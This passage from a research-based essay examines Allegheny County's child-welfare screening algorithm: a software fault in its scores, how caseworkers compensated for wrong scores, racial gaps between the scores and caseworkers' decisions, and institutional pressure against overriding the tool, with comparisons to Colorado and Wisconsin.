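In 2022 the same researchers published a longer analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, in which they counted the errors. Among 10,946 reports, the score shown was too low in 53 percent, too high in 24 percent and correct in only 22 percent. Most of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the mandatory screen-in label. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had the label, 1,958 did not, so more than two-thirds lacked the county's strongest safeguard for high-scoring children.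 Only 41 reports had the label by mistake.

### Decisions matched the repaired score more closely

The 2020 study compared decisions made before the tool was introduced, from January 2015 to July 2016, with decisions made afterward, from August 2016 to December 2017. The researchers left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports for which caseworkers had a score and could choose whether to investigate.

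Caseworkers screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for. But they changed which families they chose. Among reports whose repaired score was high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch. They screened in fewer families with low or middle scores.

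They also often overrode the tool. They screened in only 66 percent of the reports that appeared with a mandatory screen-in label, and 57 percent when the label was a mistake.

The results are clearest for scores that were too low. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, caseworkers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose repaired score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Reports that should have been mandatory screen-ins were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the caseworker saw, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

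Investigators, who never saw the scores, tended to agree with these choices. When caseworkers screened in underestimated families in the 11 to 15 range, investigators accepted more than half of them for services, compared with 15 percent of other families in that range.

Across all screened-in reports, the share accepted for services rose from 18 to 21 percent after the launch. This is weaker evidence that screening improved, because acceptance also depends on county policy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarizes a later comparison, in which the chance of opening a case after an investigation fell by 20 percent. For abuse reports, which are screened without the tool, it fell by 18.4 percent.

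### Correcting an error without knowing about it

The fault did not affect the caller's account or the county's records system, where caseworkers could still look up the family's correct history. A screener who finds four earlier reports there does not need to know that the model counted none of them. She sees a worrying history and recommends an investigation, even if the score is only 11.

Many caseworkers probably formed a view before the score appeared. In a county survey, more than 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further after a high score, often because they had already searched them. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners sorted calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some of the calls they had judged not serious received high scores a week or two later.

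This makes "correcting" too strong a word for what happened. Anyone who judges families by their records will tend to agree more with a score computed from the right records than one computed from the wrong ones, so even a caseworker who ignored the score completely would seem to correct it. Before anyone at the hotline could see a score, screen-in rates already rose with the score the model would have given.

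The change at the launch suggests that caseworkers did not ignore the tool. Oddly, though, they investigated reports that deserved the label at the same rate whether or not it appeared. The 2022 paper offers two explanations. The screen still showed fairly high scores for most of these families, so caseworkers had some warning. The tool may also have made caseworkers pay more attention to family history in general, even when the score was wrong.

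In its 2024 review, the county more confidently treats the study as evidence that staff find the tool helpful without relying on it too much. The study does rule out blind obedience, because decisions did not always follow the score shown. But it can't show how often caseworkers noticed that a score looked wrong and deliberately set it aside.

In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did. Some told a supervisor or the technology staff. Caseworkers could compensate for a wrong score in an individual case, but only the county and its developers could find the fault that caused it. The fault still lasted about two and a half years from the launch, and the county later acknowledged that its early quality checks had been inadequate.

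The fault could also have made blame harder to assign. Suppose a screener sees a score of 9 and closes the report, and the child is later badly hurt. A reviewer who reruns the model with the right inputs might get a 19. Unless the county has kept the original score, it will look as if the screener overrode a warning that she never received.

### What the repaired score can't reveal

The repaired score is the number the model would have produced if the software had worked. It can differ from the child's true risk, and it keeps any bias in the model or its records. If a child is in danger but her family has few records, both the shown and repaired scores can be low. A caseworker who follows the shown score then makes a mistake that comparing the two scores does not detect.

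Anyone who opens a case file can see that a history is missing, but the file doesn't show whether the model is biased against one group. The Allegheny results are therefore good evidence that caseworkers can make up for wrong inputs, but little evidence on whether they can make up for a biased model that works as designed.

Acceptance for services is a partial check, because it doesn't come from the model. But investigators read the same records as screeners, and when a screener closes a report, nobody learns whether the family would have been accepted.

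The errors were also not random. Only a family with a history can have it wrongly set to zero, so the underestimated families were more likely to have long records. The researchers confirmed that they could partly predict the size of the error from a family's data. Caseworkers may have screened in these families more often because the families were in more trouble, even compared with others who had the same repaired score.

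### Mistaken labels may have had more influence

The 2022 analysis addresses some of these problems by accounting for the month, the individual screener and the type of allegation. It uses a somewhat different selection of reports, and its screen-in rates are higher overall. The rise among reports that deserved a mandatory screen-in is nearly the same, from 65 to 77 percent.

Caseworkers were again more likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low than a comparable family whose score was correct, with odds about 70 percent higher. Once investigated, these families were also more likely to receive services or have a closed case reopened, so the additional investigations seem to have been justified.

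A mistaken label multiplied a family's odds of being investigated by about two and a half, compared with families who had similar repaired scores and no label. The families investigated because of a mistaken label were less likely to need services. The first study had made it look as though caseworkers recognized the error, because it compared the 57 percent screen-in rate for mistakenly labeled reports with the 66 percent rate for all labeled reports. It should have compared them with reports on similar families without a label.

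With only 41 such reports, neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. The first study's comparison is also weak if it rested on about 41 reports, because the 57 percent would then have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, enough to include 66 percent. The researchers describe a slight tendency towards automation bias when a label was shown. This is plausible, because the label was the only part of the system that made disagreeing take extra work.

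Caseworkers also seem to have been better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) examined 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018, comparing those with the same displayed score and similar allegations. Caseworkers were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report when its score was too low than when it was correct, but under 4 points less likely when it was too high.

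Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about avoiding missed harm than about avoiding needless investigations. That fits the lopsided blame described earlier, but other explanations are possible. Four unexpected reports in a file are easier to notice than the absence of anything alarming. The overestimates may also have been smaller than the underestimates, but the size of the errors is unknown because the analysis recorded only their direction.

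### Caseworkers who never worked without the tool

The 2020 study did not settle whether the caseworkers' experience explains why the wrong scores did so little damage. Many of them had learned to read records before the tool existed. If that experience was the reason, the protection would disappear as they left.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary or occasional staff, who together handled about a quarter of the reports.

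Junior screeners' decisions followed the shown score slightly more closely. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Senior screeners also investigated a larger share of families at every score, with a difference of about 7 percentage points at a score of 10. Supervisors sometimes gave the more complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain part of this gap.

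Yet junior screeners coped with the fault as well as senior ones. Among reports without a mandatory screen-in label, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. These differences were not statistically significant. Screeners who had never done the job without a score could evidently still read a file and reach their own view.

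This is encouraging, but it covers only the first two years. Junior screeners could still learn how to question a score from senior colleagues, who handled about 41 percent of the reports. The results might differ in an office where nobody remembers working without the tool. In 2024 the county planned to add an onboarding module on the tool's science and implementation, and to give individual feedback on overrides. The 2020 study had pointed to a different kind of training, in how to use the other sources of data.

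During the period studied, a screener who distrusted a low score could recommend an investigation. Since December 2018, some reports with low scores have been closed by default. If the same fault happened now, a family with several earlier reports and no child under seven could have its new report closed by default because the model had missed the earlier ones. A screener who found them would need a supervisor to override the default.

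## Allegheny County: caseworkers and the racial gap in the scores

Even with the right inputs, the Allegheny tool gave high scores to Black children much more often than to white children. Caseworkers' decisions differed less by race than the scores did. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, measured how much smaller the racial gap in decisions was and then asked caseworkers why.

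### What the tool would have done alone

The county has never used the score alone to decide which reports to investigate, so Cheng and colleagues devised a hypothetical rule under which every report scoring 15 or more would be investigated and the rest closed. They chose 15 because caseworkers' screens marked those scores as high risk, and because roughly as many children would have been investigated under the rule as caseworkers did investigate. They used corrected scores, not the faulty ones caseworkers saw. Their records ran from August 2016 to May 2018 and covered only reports that caseworkers could choose whether to investigate.

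The rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Caseworkers screened in 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that the data they had used sometimes gave one child several identity numbers, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and the results changed somewhat.

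| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone, with a threshold of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the new data, the made-up rule no longer matches the caseworkers' workload. Under the rule, the county would have investigated about 59 percent of these children, while caseworkers investigated about 47 percent. That difference could explain part of the wider racial gap, but the gap is also larger than the caseworkers' under a stricter rule that would have led to far fewer investigations. If the county had investigated only the children who qualified for a mandatory screen-in, it would have screened in 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of nearly 12 points.

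### Frequent overrides narrow a gap by themselves

Caseworkers overrode the tool in both directions. In the original data, 22.3 percent of all Black children had a high score but were screened out, compared with 17.6 percent of all white children. Another 13.1 percent of Black children and about 19.5 percent of white children had a score below 15 but were screened in.

Within each score group, caseworkers screened in Black children more often than white children. They screened in about 69 percent of high-scoring Black children and 65 percent of high-scoring white children. Among children who scored below 15, they screened in about 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children. The figures above make caseworkers look more skeptical of high scores for Black families because more Black children had high scores, so there were more of those scores to override.

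A short calculation shows how the gap could shrink anyway. Let a be the share of high-scoring children whom caseworkers screen in and b the share of other children. If neither share depends on race, then

gap in decisions = (a − b) × gap in high scores.

Across both races, a was about 67 percent and b about 42 percent. Multiplying the 25-point difference by the tool's 20-point gap gives about 5 points. If caseworkers had overridden the tool this often but without regard to race, their gap would have been about 5 points rather than the actual 9.

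This doesn't prove that caseworkers were biased. Among high-scoring children, Black children may have scored 20 more often than white children, or their parents may have faced more serious allegations. But it does mean that a smaller gap than the tool's is weak evidence that caseworkers spotted racial bias in the scores. Tossing a coin for every report would have removed the gap, so the reasons for the overrides matter more than its size.

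### How caseworkers explained their decisions

In July 2021 the researchers watched nine hotline caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. In one report, a friend accused a single mother of using drugs and neglecting her four children. The score was 11, which the caseworker considered low. She recommended an investigation because the case combined the drug allegation with young children, an earlier truancy report and pressing dental problems. With only one or two of these, she would have closed the report.

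Another family scored 20. It had several earlier reports and more than 50 contacts with public mental health and addiction services. The caseworker had predicted a high score before running the tool, but she wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing.

Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public agencies and too low if they had little record. Since Black families in the county tend to have longer records, discounting those records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody thought about race. The county has said that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. One supervisor answered that other records common among people on benefits could still raise their scores.

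Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five caseworkers considered race as a clue to bias in the reporting. One described a 15-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist in five years. The caseworker believed the dentist knew this but had not reported the family because the boy was white. Caseworkers also discussed doubtful reports across their cubicles, and the researchers suspect that this evened out individual biases.

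These reasons are sensible, but the interviews can't show that they produced the earlier figures. The interviews took place more than three years after the last decision, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed staff the racial gaps before asking what they thought of them, which invites people to find an explanation. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome."

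### Who was more accurate

Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, and caseworkers were right for 46.5 percent. In the new data, the tool alone would have been right for 48.4 percent, and caseworkers were right for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

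The original figures for individual scores are less favorable to caseworkers. At every score from 15 up, caseworkers were right more often than a rule that investigated everyone, but at every score from 1 to 9 they were right less often than a rule that closed every report. At a score of 2, for example, caseworkers were right for 79 percent of children, and closing every report would have been right for 94 percent. White children were more likely to have low scores, so caseworkers narrowed the racial gap partly by investigating low-scoring white families. By this measure, many of those investigations were needless.

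The measure has serious faults, however. It treats a missed harm and a needless investigation as equally bad. By this measure, an agency that closed every report would have been right for about 78 percent of children in the original figures, well ahead of both the tool and the caseworkers. The measure also relies on placement, which depends partly on the screening decision.

Caseworkers were trying to predict something different from what the score predicted. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was drunk. Five caseworkers and two supervisors did not see a new report as a sign of danger. The researchers watched one caseworker handle a report from a divorced couple who had reported each other three times, though none of the allegations had been confirmed.

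### The county's reply

When Associated Press reporters asked about these findings, Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff use the tool. The county also objected that the researchers had used old data, according to the story the Pulitzer Center published. The repeated analysis addresses the objection about old data.

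Dalton is right that no family faced the made-up rule, and that comparing it with caseworkers' decisions can't show whether the tool made those decisions better or worse. But the scores were real, and the county relies on caseworkers' freedom to override them as its safeguard. One way to measure a safeguard's effect is to calculate what would happen without it. If caseworkers had never overridden the scores, the racial gap would have been more than twice as wide.

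Bruce Noel, who oversees the hotline staff, told the reporters that the families his staff deal with will score higher than white middle-class families, who have less contact with public systems.

### Design choices behind the gap

The ACLU audit traces part of the gap to decisions the developers made when they built the tool. It examined the version in use in July 2021.

One decision was to give a household the score of its highest-scoring child. When people were scored individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black people received most scores, with exceptions at 1 and 20. When households were scored, 33 percent of those with a Black member would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of the others. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so larger families don't explain the gap.

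The developers also reported the tool's accuracy mostly for individual children, although caseworkers act on the household score. When assessed by household, the tool sometimes had more false positives and larger racial differences in accuracy.

The choice of records also affects the scores. Among children named as alleged victims, Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have been on juvenile probation. A mental health or addiction record for the alleged perpetrator, the type of record at issue in the disability complaints, raised some scores by up to three points when everything else was identical. When the auditors refitted the model without these records or any variable that permanently marks a person for past contact with a public system, the AUC fell by less than 0.01.

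The developers had little principled basis for some of their thresholds. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they described the threshold for choosing variables as "rather arbitrary". They made a similar choice in defining the high-risk label as scores of 18 to 20. Only about 15 percent of individual children score in that range, but the tool gives each household the highest score in the home, which puts a third of Black households in it.

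The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. Staff already had to assess every child on a report before the tool existed, which partly answers the criticism of household scores. It explains why the tool scores every child, but not why the caseworker sees only the highest score. Dalton told the AP that the county was considering adding private insurance data to give the tool more information about middle-class and wealthier families. This could make the scores more even, but it would also bring more families' medical histories into the system.

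### Why the gap could fall after the tool arrived

In the GroupLens blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, which has the same title as the study, one of the researchers asks how recommendations with a wider racial gap could lead caseworkers to decisions with a narrower one. A 2019 evaluation had found that the gap in investigations fell from 9 to 7 points after the tool's launch, and the county credited the tool.

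*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the racial gap in investigations before and after the tool's launch, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the launch, caseworkers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving at least one white child and no Black children. This gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with similar risk scores and allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and narrowed by 3.1 points.

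The change was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points from about 9. Before the launch, caseworkers had investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white families. A default that applies to both groups leaves caseworkers less room to treat them differently. The gap also varied less among 29 individual screeners after the launch.

The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared caseworkers' decisions with the tool's recommendations, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared caseworkers' decisions after the launch with those before it. The following example uses invented investigation rates. It assumes that 32 percent of Black children and 21 percent of white children have a top score, which is close to the real shares.

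| | Top-scoring Black children investigated | Top-scoring white children investigated | Gap among top scorers | Contribution to the gap among all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 9.8 points |
| With the default and some overrides | 80% | 77% | 3 points | 9.4 points |
| With the default and no overrides | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 11 points |

The default makes caseworkers treat high-scoring families more alike, but it also sends more investigators to a group with a larger share of Black children. If caseworkers never overrode the default, the second effect would outweigh the first, and the overall racial gap would be wider than it was before the tool.

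Which gap matters more depends on what the scores mean. If a score of 19 indicates the same danger for every family, treating all families with that score alike is fair, and a higher investigation rate for Black families may be justified. If surveillance has inflated Black families' scores, treating equal scores equally carries that bias into the decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, judged by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. By that test, the unjustified gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to between 6 and 7. The test depends on the county's own removal decisions, which may be biased too.

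The study also found fewer missed cases. The rate of closed reports followed by a foster care placement within six months fell by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. The racial gap in removals within three months roughly halved, although this result was significant only at the 10 percent level when abuse reports were the comparison group.

It is unclear how much of the change came from the tool. The gap across all reports dropped sharply in the first year but then widened again, and only the change among high scorers lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' data, which start in 2015, show a fall of less than one point. An unpublished analysis by the tool's developers, which the county gave the AP in 2022, found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations.

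The faulty scores also make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the mandatory screen-in default. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the fault as affecting a small fraction of reports, but it kept the mandatory screen-in label off most of the reports that should have had one. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, still work with the county and disclose interests in a company that does data consulting. Replication by people without those ties would make their results more convincing, though the ties are no reason to dismiss the results.

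### Mixed results in other counties

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether such tools widen or narrow disparities. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that access to a score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. Haim and Vaithianathan summarize a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues, which found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities fell in other counties in the same state.

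Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states. After agencies adopted risk scores, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children, while the rate for white children did not change significantly. They confirmed it more often for poor children and for those the tools rated as high risk. The effects again varied by county. Parker and Eiermann both studied tools that agencies use once an investigation has begun, so their findings may not apply to tools used at a hotline. The findings suggest that an agency could narrow its racial gap while intervening more often in poor families, and that it would miss the increase if it monitored only race.

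### Relying on overrides that the rules discourage

Allegheny County relies on caseworkers to keep the racial gap in its risk scores from carrying over in full to its investigations. To close a report labeled high-risk, a caseworker needs a supervisor to document an override, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that investigating a family labeled low-risk needs no such approval. The rules therefore make overrides harder where they are most relevant to the gap, in reports on high-scoring families, who are disproportionately Black.

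Some staff believe the rules are stricter than they are. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that any high-risk report absolutely had to be screened in, although the requirement applied only to reports with the mandatory label.

A supervisor who approves an override takes a personal risk. If the override was right, it narrows the racial gap only slightly, and nobody can see that effect without comparing thousands of decisions.

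Encouraging more overrides would not solve this alone. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right, the default helped because it stopped caseworkers from treating Black and white families differently when they had the same score, and looser rules could bring that difference back. The county would need to check which overrides caseworkers had good reasons for, and whether they grant overrides equally to Black and white families.

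Most of the staff who spoke to the researchers were not trying to narrow the racial gap. If their successors followed the scores more closely, the gap could widen even if none of their individual decisions looked wrong.

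## Allegheny County: pressure not to override

Allegheny County's caseworkers can make up for the tool's errors only if they are willing to override it, and some said they had become less willing. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine hotline screeners and four supervisors, apparently on the same 2021 visits that produced the interviews about race. Several of these caseworkers described following a score against their own judgment, even though they did not trust the model.

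Thirteen people in one office can't show how common this was, and people may also overstate their own independence. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch a report from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to make a screen-in mandatory. The researchers saw hotline screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, so one such reversal is striking, but seven are too few to reliably estimate the usual rate.

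### Monthly meetings about overrides

An analytics team at the agency held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Some of the caseworkers attended these meetings and others only heard about them. None knew of an official limit on overrides, but they believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor thought someone was checking that "the majority of those high risk protocols are being assigned", meaning sent for investigation.

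A supervisor described how this affects a single report. The family's history produces the high-risk label, but the caller has alleged nothing serious and the screener sees no safety concern. The screener asks whether she has to send the report for investigation anyway. The supervisor talks it through with her, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

The limit may never have existed, and Kawakami and colleagues don't mention anyone being punished for exceeding it. But a supervisor who believes there is a limit and doesn't know what it is has good reason to stay well below it.

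A monthly count is also a poor way to find bad overrides. Suppose an office receives 40 labeled reports a month and its supervisors override 30 percent of them on average. By chance alone, the number of overrides would fall between 7 and 17 (18 to 43 percent) in about 19 months out of 20. A supervisor could therefore be questioned about a high count even though she was judging families the same way as the month before. The count would also rise in a month with more trivial reports about families with long records, which are the reports where an override is most likely to be right.

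### Extra work for the caseworker who disagrees

Staff had to write an explanation to override a high-risk label, but the county did not ask for a similar explanation when they followed it. The tool's designers wanted this step to slow staff down and make them reflect. Staff found it tedious and saw no value in it, and some may have followed a label they disagreed with to avoid writing the explanation.

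The blame calculation at the start can include this cost. It set the blame for a needless investigation at 1 and the blame for an override followed by harm at r. Let c be the trouble of writing the explanation and attracting the analytics team's attention. The caseworker pays c for every override, including the correct ones, so if she cares only about protecting herself, she screens out when

p × r + c < 1 − p, or equivalently p < (1 − c)/(1 + r).

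With r = 5, her threshold is 17 percent when overriding adds no burden (c = 0) and 8 percent when c is 0.5. Once c reaches 1, she never overrides, even if she is certain the child is safe. It doesn't take much paperwork to raise c to 1, because the blame for a needless investigation is often close to zero.

The people who maintain the tool were also supposed to learn from the explanation which scores looked wrong. One supervisor complained that there was usually no sign anyone had read the comments. Others received replies defending the score and found them unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. "We are told why we're wrong," one of them said, and some stopped commenting.

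Some of those replies may well have been correct, because staff still thought that welfare records raised a family's score after the model had stopped using them. But showing that the model worked as designed doesn't answer a caseworker who says a particular family is safe. The earlier software fault also gave the county a practical reason to encourage complaints.

Caseworkers told Kawakami and colleagues that they discussed the tool's faults with each other less often than before, and believed they also disagreed with it less. The researchers did not count overrides, so the second claim relies on the workers' memory. According to the county's 2024 review, supervisors still regularly override the defaults. But if the critical conversations have become rarer, new workers lose a way to learn when to doubt a score. Cheng and Chouldechova had advised agencies with high staff turnover to find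 ways to preserve what experienced workers know.

### Keeping the model's workings from staff

Most of the caseworkers knew very little about how the tool calculated a score. They remembered brief training, years earlier, in how to run it and read the result. The county told them little more because its managers and the tool's designers feared that staff who understood the model would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. But the county published technical documents about the tool online.

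Staff experimented with the tool. They bet on what a family's score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. One supervisor ran it several times on what looked like the same information and saw the score fall from 14 to 7. A screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

Their guesses were often right. They correctly believed that earlier reports on a family raised its score. They also believed that adding people to a report raised the score, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but adding more children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy report and saw the score go up.

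This secrecy makes the written explanation harder, because the caseworker has to justify overriding a score without knowing which records produced it, while the people who reply to her do know. An override is easier to justify when she can point to a fact the tool has misread. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the report included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff knew this, saw no other immediate danger and overrode the score.

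The fear of manipulation is reasonable. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff at a private nonprofit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. The state requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool, in which a caseworker rates a foster child on 104 items. An algorithm uses the ratings to recommend mental health services and a type of foster home, and to set the foster parents' pay. They found that caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise that pay, often because they feared the child would otherwise lose a stable home. Experienced staff showed new ones how to do this without attracting attention.

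Allegheny's hotline staff have far fewer inputs to adjust, because their tool takes most of its information from databases, but they do choose which people and what type of allegation to list on a report. One caseworker who believed the allegation type affected the score was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. So secrecy about the model did not remove the temptation to adjust the inputs, and a caseworker who guesses wrong about how the model works can distort the record without getting the score she wanted.

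Giving staff more information might not be enough for them to understand the tool, either. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, had three hours of mandatory training on their own tool, but Eiermann and colleagues heard some admit that they had not read the training materials or did not know what the scores meant. They played guessing games with the scores too.

### Complaints from investigators

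Allegheny's hotline staff also felt pressure to override the score. The investigators who visit families complained to one supervisor about reports screened in only because of the high-risk label. The supervisor found these complaints hard to answer because investigators never see the score. Withholding it may stop them from prejudging a family, but it also means they cannot tell why they received a report with no obvious danger. Some hotline staff wanted the tool to give reasons that they could pass on.

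The same supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 while the researchers watched, partly to spare the investigators extra work. One screener guessed that following the tool every time would require at least 50 percent more investigators. That guess is probably too high, because under the hypothetical rule in the previous section, the county would have investigated about a quarter more children than it did.

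These complaints give hotline staff a reason to avoid needless investigations, which otherwise affect them very little. Suppose the complaints double the weight the caseworker gives a needless investigation, from 1 to 2. With r = 5 and c = 0.5, she screens out when 5p + 0.5 < 2(1 − p). Her threshold is then 21 percent, above the 17 percent she started with before anyone asked her for paperwork. The analytics team and the investigators have together moved her threshold from 17 to 8 to 21 percent without giving her any new information about a family.

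The investigators' view isn't a neutral check, since an overworked investigator may resent justified visits as well as needless ones. But unlike the analytics team, investigators meet the families.

### A two-year forecast and the child's safety now

Hotline staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. A teenager with a long record of contact with public services may get a high score when someone reports him for skipping school. One supervisor said it was easy to disagree with the tool in such a case, because truancy by itself doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk.

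The score and the supervisor could both be right. If the boy's family has been in trouble for years, he may be fairly likely to enter foster care eventually, even though nothing in the new report suggests that anyone is hurting or neglecting him. Closing the report counts as an override, although it doesn't contradict the forecast. An analytics team that counts overrides can't distinguish this supervisor from one who carelessly missed a pattern of neglect.

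The designers chose the long horizon because they expected staff to concentrate on the latest incident and wanted the tool to add what staff were likely to miss. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department said that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation" and that getting them to trust the score would take time. The deputy director had a point, because neglect can consist of many incidents that each look minor.

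Staff also had objections besides distrust. Some thought that a long-term forecast should play no part in their decision. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. The same screener had understood that the tool was meant to find families the agency had overlooked, but saw it flag families the agency already investigated repeatedly. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to weigh it against a report that described no danger.

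Whether they should weigh it depends on what an investigation is for. If it is meant to offer help before a family gets worse, a two-year forecast is relevant, and a call that reports nothing serious doesn't settle whether to investigate. But the legal grounds for an investigation depend on the reported conduct, and Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the predictions of the tool they studied don't fully match the legal standard for screening. Allegheny's tool comes slightly closer because, since 2018, it has included the broad type of allegation, though none of the details.

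### Which pressures recur elsewhere

For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) held 26 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies, then discussed their first findings in focus groups with 39 people. Staff there also found the tool hard to understand and said it did not fit the content of the reports or the requirements of the law. Supervisors were especially likely to value it as a source of information and accountability.

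Farley and colleagues do not list pressure to agree with the score among the main difficulties. Teams in those agencies discussed each report together and could reach a decision that differed from the prediction. This suggests that the pressure in Allegheny comes more from its rules and monitoring than from having a score. However, the focus groups also included the tool's developers and evaluators, and caseworkers may have been reluctant to complain in front of them.

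In Wisconsin, by contrast, caseworkers looked further ahead than the tool did. CANS rates a child's behavior over the past 30 days, while the caseworkers were thinking about trauma that might last for years. One foster child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop working to look after the child. Staff raised the ratings in advance because CANS could not record a crisis they knew was coming. Caseworkers therefore don't always need a tool to make them look ahead.

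Most of those interviewed in Wisconsin said they had to use the foster care placement CANS recommended. They could not openly reject it, so they changed the ratings, and the agency's data no longer showed what the children needed. Allegheny's staff could openly reject a recommendation, though they sometimes chose not to, so its system at least records the disagreements that staff are willing to express.

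The Wisconsin agency had also built its own tool, 7ei, which its staff liked much better. A team meets to score each case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the caregivers' capacity, and tracks the scores over time. If a score gets worse, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do. Only one member has to know the scoring rules, so the others are free to talk about the family. Saxena and Guha think these meetings help keep overworked staff from defaulting to the tool as a safe way to avoid responsibility.

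Allegheny's hotline could not simply copy this. The 7ei tool makes no prediction that a caseworker could override, and the teams using it have much more time than hotline staff do. The favorable reports also come mostly from supervisors and consultants, and only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers.

### The county's reasons for watching overrides

The county has good reasons to track overrides. Some will be careless, and unlimited overrides could bring back the racial differences that the mandatory screen-in seems to have reduced. One Allegheny screener thought decisions had become a little more consistent since the county adopted the tool. Another found the score useful when a report described a dirty house and it was hard to separate risk from personal distaste.

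Haim and Vaithianathan describe what they call an "adherence paradox". A tool may have little effect if staff are free to ignore it, but an agency can increase its effect only by building it into a rule. They suggest that agencies consider investigating high-scoring reports by default and requiring a team that disagrees to give its reasons. This would be close to Allegheny's system. They are less worried about automation bias where a team discusses every report, as in the county they studied, but at Allegheny's hotline one screener and one supervisor are officially responsible for each report.

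The reasons for monitoring overrides apply equally to needless investigations. Staff said the monthly meetings were used to find reports that should not have been closed. Staff did not have to explain sending a report for investigation against their own judgment, so the county had no record of how often this happened. In 2024 the county planned to give individual feedback on overrides. This could provide the useful replies that staff had lacked in 2021, if it covers the families involved and not only each supervisor's override rate.

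## Colorado: trials of a score that caseworkers were free to ignore

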